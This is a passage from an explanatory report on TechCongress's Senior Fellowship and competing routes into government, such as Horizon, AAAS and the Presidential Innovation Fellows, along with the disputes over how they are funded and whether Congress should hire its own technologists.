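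Jin had led revisions of the New York Privacy Act and AI bills for State Senator Gonzalez, so she had more experience writing legislation than most newcomers to Congress. It is unclear whether she worked on the moratorium. Sanders introduced the Senate version between 11 March and 30 April, judging by its bill number, as fellows were settling in. Another of Ocasio-Cortez's AI bills, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. The Senate passed it on 13 January, before Jin had joined a congressional office.

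Reichert's placement with Wyden shows how an office's AI work can easily be credited to the wrong fellow. Wyden remained the Senate sponsor of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and in October 2026 he introduced a bill that would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. CBS News described the bill as a response to fears about AI in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. But Reichert covered privacy, cybersecurity and consumer protection, and unemployment insurance doesn't clearly fall under any of them.

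### The fellows of 2024

The TechCongress list of placements for January 2024 has 13 names and no track labels. TechCongress's individual announcements call three of them senior:

- Alex Moix, a security engineer and intelligence analyst, covered cybersecurity, technology and telecommunications for Warner.
- Brandon Read, a technologist from the private sector, worked for Senator Alex Padilla of California on online platforms, digital literacy, fair markets and AI's effects on workers.
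- Sarah Harris, who had worked in industry, research and teaching, covered AI, internet access, privacy and digital services for Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico.

Read's portfolio included AI and jobs two years before Straka's did. Warner's two Senior Fellows, by contrast, covered quite different subjects, which suggests that a fellow's portfolio depends on the office's needs that year as well as the fellow's skills.

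Dean Alderucci, who worked on AI for the House Science Committee, may well have been a Senior Fellow, but no source confirms it. TechCongress's entry for him has a headline but no text. A disclosure form published by the U.S. House of Representatives gives his title as "Congressional Innovation Fellow", but whoever filled it in may have omitted "Senior". Alderucci had been director of research at Carnegie Mellon University's Center for AI and Patent Analysis and had taught graduate courses, according to International Center for Law & Economics' *Dean Alderucci*. With that experience, he would probably have met the eight-year minimum.

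Of the fellows from these two years, Dean Alderucci has the strongest claim to a piece of AI policy. AI Accelerator Institute's *Dean Alderucci*, a conference biography, calls him the lead author of the report by the House's bipartisan AI task force. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, and this one also calls the report the most comprehensive AI policy document by any legislature, so his lead authorship needs confirmation from someone else who worked on the report. In 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte put more than 20 bipartisan proposals from the report into the American Leadership in AI Act, which Steptoe listed as introduced in August.

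The same biography lists Alderucci as a "Senior Advisor for Artificial Intelligence", which refers to his role at the committee, not his TechCongress track.

### Whether "senior" means a more senior post

In 2026, two of the seven Senior Fellows went to committees, compared with three of the eight Standard fellows. Committee staff tend to specialise and work more directly on hearings and bills, so one might expect a larger share of Senior Fellows there if they got higher posts. However, one more committee placement would have given the senior group the higher share.

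Chance alone could easily have produced this split. If TechCongress had filled the five committee places by drawing names at random from the fifteen fellows, two Senior Fellows would have been the most likely result, and the chance of two or fewer would have been 57 percent. Four or five would have come up about one time in ten. The sample is therefore too small to show whether either track has a modest advantage. Committee places are not reserved for Senior Fellows, since three Standard fellows got them.

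Committee placements are also an imperfect measure of rank, because fellows choose which offices to pursue and some may prefer the wider range of subjects in a Member office. It is hard to say, for example, whether Landrum, who works on how the Appropriations Committee runs its proceedings, has a higher post than Jin, who covers several areas of AI policy for a single representative.

The portfolios don't separate the tracks either. AI appears in four of the seven senior portfolios and five of the eight standard ones, and several subjects have a fellow from each track:

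| Subject | Senior Fellow | Standard fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Mango, House China committee, majority | Alexander Koch, House Foreign Affairs Committee, majority |
| Data centres | Jin, Rep. Ocasio-Cortez | Jeremy Yu, Rep. Julie Fedorchak |
| Privacy | Reichert, Sen. Wyden | Matthew McMillan, Rep. Lori Trahan |

The backgrounds of senior and Standard fellows also overlap more than their titles imply. Two Standard fellows had already led work at large technology companies: Yalini Prabhakaran led responsible AI at GitHub, and Elizabeth Merrigan led teen content safety for Facebook's app. Fellows' job titles within each office and their supervisors' names would be better evidence of rank, but TechCongress's placement announcement doesn't include them.

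## Other mid-career routes into government and the dispute over who pays

The closest alternatives to the Senior Fellowship are the Horizon Fellowship, the science and technology fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme and an ordinary job on congressional staff. There are many others, including the programmes for geologists, veterans and specialists in ageing listed in the U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026).

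| Route | Experience | Branch | Length | Pay | Funder | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Fellowship | Eight or more years of work or postgraduate study | Congress | 12 months | $100,600 | TechCongress, from foundation grants | Technology policy in general |
| Horizon Fellowship | Three or more years or a PhD; senior level, 12 or more years | Congress, federal agencies or think tanks | 12 months, with a possible second term | $130,000; senior level, $190,000 or more | Horizon, from foundations and individual donors | AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies |
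| AAAS and partner societies | Usually a PhD | Congress or federal agencies | 12 months, from September | Depends on the sponsor | Federal government, foundations, scientific societies | All of science and engineering |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Established technologists | Federal agencies | 12 months | Federal salary | Federal government | Agencies' technology projects |
| Permanent congressional staff | Up to the office | Congress | Open-ended | Up to the office | Congress | Whatever the office needs |

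### Which route suits whom

Horizon is the most direct competitor and pays better. The terms above come from its 2027 announcement, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Someone with eight years' experience would earn $29,400 more there than at TechCongress, plus $17,000 towards benefits. Horizon's senior level is new and also requires extensive leadership experience. Horizon expects to place these fellows in roles with greater responsibility, such as advising senior decision-makers. TechCongress does not promise its Senior Fellows such roles.

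Horizon's timetable is also easier for people with jobs. Fellows train remotely and part-time from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start in the summer, so they can keep their jobs until they know where they will work. TechCongress fellows move to Washington in January, before they have a host office. People could apply to both programmes in 2026, but TechCongress planned to choose its fellows in mid-November and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of that month, so anyone who got into TechCongress might have had to reply before hearing from Horizon.

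Horizon is the better choice for a specialist in AI or biotechnology, especially one who would also consider an agency or a think tank. The Senior Fellowship suits someone who is sure they want to work in Congress and has broader interests. Moore has called it "a red flag" when applicants want to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency.

People who already have relevant experience could earn even more through Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places them in executive branch offices to work on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and at least $250,000 for people ready for a senior role. Applications closed on 22 July 2026. Horizon's announcement of the programme, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, also mentions Tech Force, a federal scheme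 launched in 2025 that hires technologists for limited terms.

The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme is for people who would rather build things. It is run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing. In April 2026, GSA announced a class of 17, spread across ten agencies for a year, including the Department of Energy and the Coast Guard. Their projects include building AI tools to speed up infrastructure permits and implementing a law on reporting cyberattacks. In 2024, the programme also recruited a class of 11 to work solely on AI, according to GSA's *Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence*.

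A permanent job makes the most sense for someone who already knows they want to stay in Congress. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* lists five fellows from 2025 whom congressional offices hired. Among them, Connor Sandagata became a policy advisor to Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and data centre permits, and Ilona Bodnar became a technical policy advisor to the Senate's homeland security committee. Such jobs are scarce, and a newcomer without contacts may find it easier to get in through a fellowship.

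### Writing a bill as an AAAS fellow

AAAS runs the oldest and largest of these fellowships. It has sent scientists to Congress and federal agencies for 50 years and placed more than 270 in 2023, according to Bordelon's 2023 Politico article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. It suits researchers who want to choose which branch of government they work in, or who work in science more broadly.

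Kiri Wagstaff, one of the fellows that year, had worked on machine learning at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 2003 to 2022. AAAS was assembling a special group of six AI fellows for the Senate. It interviewed Wagstaff on 15 August and made an offer three days later. By the end of the month, Wagstaff had flown to Washington to work for Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona.

*What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes how one bill came about. Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for AI legislation, and Kelly gave feedback and set priorities. One idea, teaching the public what AI can and cannot do, became the Consumers LEARN AI Act. The bill would have the Commerce Department write a national strategy and run a multilingual campaign, with advice on using AI for matters such as personal finance and health care.

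Wagstaff then had to find a Republican to lead the bill with Kelly, ideally someone on the Senate Commerce Committee. Some offices were busy with other AI issues, and one asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Mike Rounds eventually agreed, and the two senators introduced it on 30 July 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff's arrival. In May 2025, they joined two other senators on a new version that combined it with a similar bill. This version kept the campaign but dropped the national strategy and provided no money. Two months later, the Commerce Committee had still not acted on it.

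Wagstaff's account explains a fellow's part in a bill much more clearly than the published descriptions of B Cavello's work on the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It is self-reported, though it also credits the senator and four colleagues in Kelly's office. Wagstaff counted only 36 AAAS fellows for about 90 openings in Congress, so a good candidate should have a choice of offices.

AAAS's partner societies choose and sponsor their own fellows. Henneberry (2022), in *S&T Fellows Make a Lasting Difference*, describes how seven successive fellows helped create a foundation that brings private money into energy research. Fellows worked on the first bill in 2017, and others took over as their terms ended, until Congress included the foundation in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. A bill usually takes longer to pass than a fellowship lasts, and handing the work to successive fellows is one way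 around that.

Henneberry works for IEEE-USA, an engineers' association that sponsored some of these fellows, and gives the fellows a little too much credit. The article says the idea for the foundation came from a fellow, but it also says two fellows met at a think tank's presentation that included the foundation among its proposals.

### TechCongress's one-time AI fellowship

TechCongress has also tried placing people in the executive branch, announcing a 12-month AI Safety Fellowship in 2024 with a stipend of $190,000. The departments of Commerce, State, Homeland Security and Energy were possible hosts. TechCongress called the programme a stopgap that would show agencies the value of hiring AI experts, and said it would not run it again. It modelled the fellowship on one from 2020 that helped Congress move its work online, after which the House set up its own digital service.

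TechCongress later renamed the programme the AI Security Fellowship. Applicants needed at least seven years of work or postgraduate study, one fewer than the Senior Fellowship now requires, and the stipend was almost twice as large. According to TechCongress, the fellows would help agencies carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example by preparing threat assessments and advising on how to test models. They were to start in August or September 2024, after a background check.

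It is unclear whether any fellows started. TechCongress's page for the fellowship says applications are closed but names no fellows or host agencies. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so any fellows who started on time would have lost the basis for their work within about five months.

The programme was also a change of approach. In December 2023, Moore had told Bordelon that TechCongress avoided fellowships on specific technologies.

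### Where fellows go next

According to TechCongress, about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry, in jobs closer to policy than their previous ones. By December 2025, 35 of the 130 fellows it had placed (27 percent) had become congressional staff. This fits Moore's 2023 estimate that two-thirds of fellows would like to stay in Congress and just under a third can.

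In a profile on a jobs board, TechCongress also makes the more flattering claim that over two-thirds of fellows stay in the "public sector". The two claims are consistent only if the public sector includes think tanks and civil society groups.

Horizon says that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government, a broader measure than the one behind TechCongress's one-third figure. If jobs at think tanks and policy jobs in industry count, nearly all TechCongress fellows might qualify too. Applicants could compare the programmes better by asking each one how many members of a recent class had a job in Congress, in an agency or elsewhere a year after finishing. They would also need separate numbers for Senior Fellows from TechCongress, because its published figures combine the two tracks.

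None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. People who leave a technology job for a year in Congress are already interested in policy, and some would have moved into it anyway. Comparing fellows with finalists who just missed a place would be more informative.

### The dispute over outside-funded fellows

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Horizon. The fellowship had begun as a project of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Horizon fellows were working for three senators who led the Senate's work on AI, and for Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before developing advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

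Some critics objected to the financial ties. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in its rival Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried more about Open Philanthropy's ideas. She feared that its focus on catastrophic risks from future AI would distract Congress from bias and misinformation, and that licences would protect the leading companies from competition.

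Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. Open Philanthropy said that it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that strict rules for the most powerful models would cost the leading companies most. However, Politico found an August 2022 document that said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview.

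Horizon listed its fellows and their hosts on its website, so Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, went too far in writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The first class also had a smaller presence in Congress than Politico's headline suggests. Open Philanthropy spent $2.87 million on 15 fellows (Open Philanthropy, 2022). Two went to Congress, three to federal agencies and ten to think tanks and other research or advocacy groups. Still, the critics were right to ask for clearer disclosure, because someone reading a senator's bill would have had no reason to look up who was paying the senator's staff.

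Bordelon's article that December was about the AAAS group that included Wagstaff. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had provided about 35 percent of the group's funding. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He had suggested the programme to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and asked friends at the companies to contribute. AAAS said that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or which office each fellow joined. Stretton answered that most people would object if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

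Wagstaff's bill would put no obligations on AI companies, which a critic might attribute to their influence. But Serena Booth, a fellow in the same group who had worked at Google, later published a paper that called strong consumer protection an "inalienable defense" for AI safety. Two examples cannot settle whether the money mattered, but they suggest that fellows with the same funders can reach quite different conclusions.

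Horizon drew criticism again in 2025, this time from the Washington Examiner. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act in the Senate. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. If the fellow did, that would count against the theory that Horizon serves the AI industry, because the bill would restrict the sales of chipmakers such as Nvidia. It would fit better with the concern that a funder's ideas can influence policy. Horizon said that each host directs its fellow's work. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

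### How TechCongress pays for its fellows

TechCongress also started with money from a technology billionaire, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Moore told Bordelon that it had since given up corporate donations in favour of foundations such as Knight and Ford. The jobs board profile gives the rules in more detail:

- TechCongress takes no money from technology companies or other corporations.
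- No funder provides more than 20 percent of its budget.
- Funders have no influence on the choice of fellows, their training or their placements.

Moore's account supports the ban on corporate money, but the profile is the only source for the 20 percent limit. Two known grants are consistent with that limit. Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* (2024) records $250,000 over two years, or $125,000 a year. Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists $450,000 in 2023 and another $450,000 in 2026, with the 2026 grant spread over 40 months, or $135,000 a year. Stipends for the 15 fellows placed in 2026 would total about $1.2 million if their terms were as long as those for 2027, so each grant would be well under 20 percent even if TechCongress had no other costs.

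TechCongress's limit on each donor's share of funding distinguishes it from Horizon more than its ban on corporate money does. Horizon also refuses corporate funding, according to fundsforNGOs, but that does not exclude money from people who made their fortunes in technology. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, 39 percent of it from Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Under TechCongress's rule, no single donor should provide that large a share. TechCongress could make this easier to verify by publishing each funder's share.

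InfluenceWatch has also questioned whether TechCongress is truly nonpartisan, since much of Moore's earlier work was for Democrats. The programme divides its places between the parties, which is a fair answer to that concern.

### Why Congress relies on fellows

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the centre-right American Enterprise Institute, has a more basic objection. In 2023, he told Bordelon that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds up its own expertise. In 2026, he said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that the fellowships were broadly positive, especially when they persuade people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress relied on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself".

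Congress used to have more experts of its own. In 1972, it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports over 23 years at the request of committee leaders. A board of about a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. Republicans closed the office in 1995 as part of a drive for smaller government. Since 2019, a team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has done some of the same work. Kosar called it "better than nothing". The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100.

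A new Office of Technology Assessment would not fully replace fellows. It could give both parties the same independent analysis and keep its knowledge from one Congress to the next, but a senator would still need someone to turn its reports into hearing questions or changes to a bill, which fellows do for the offices that host them.

Without fellows, Congress would also still depend on outsiders. As a staffer, Moore had to ask a large technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. An office with its own technologist can better question what it hears on such a trip.

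Cost is not a convincing reason for Congress to leave this to foundations. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, estimated that a modern Office of Technology Assessment would cost close to $100 million a year. The stipends for TechCongress's 2026 class total just over 1 percent of that. Congress could hire the same number of technologists permanently, at considerably higher pay, for a small fraction of that amount.
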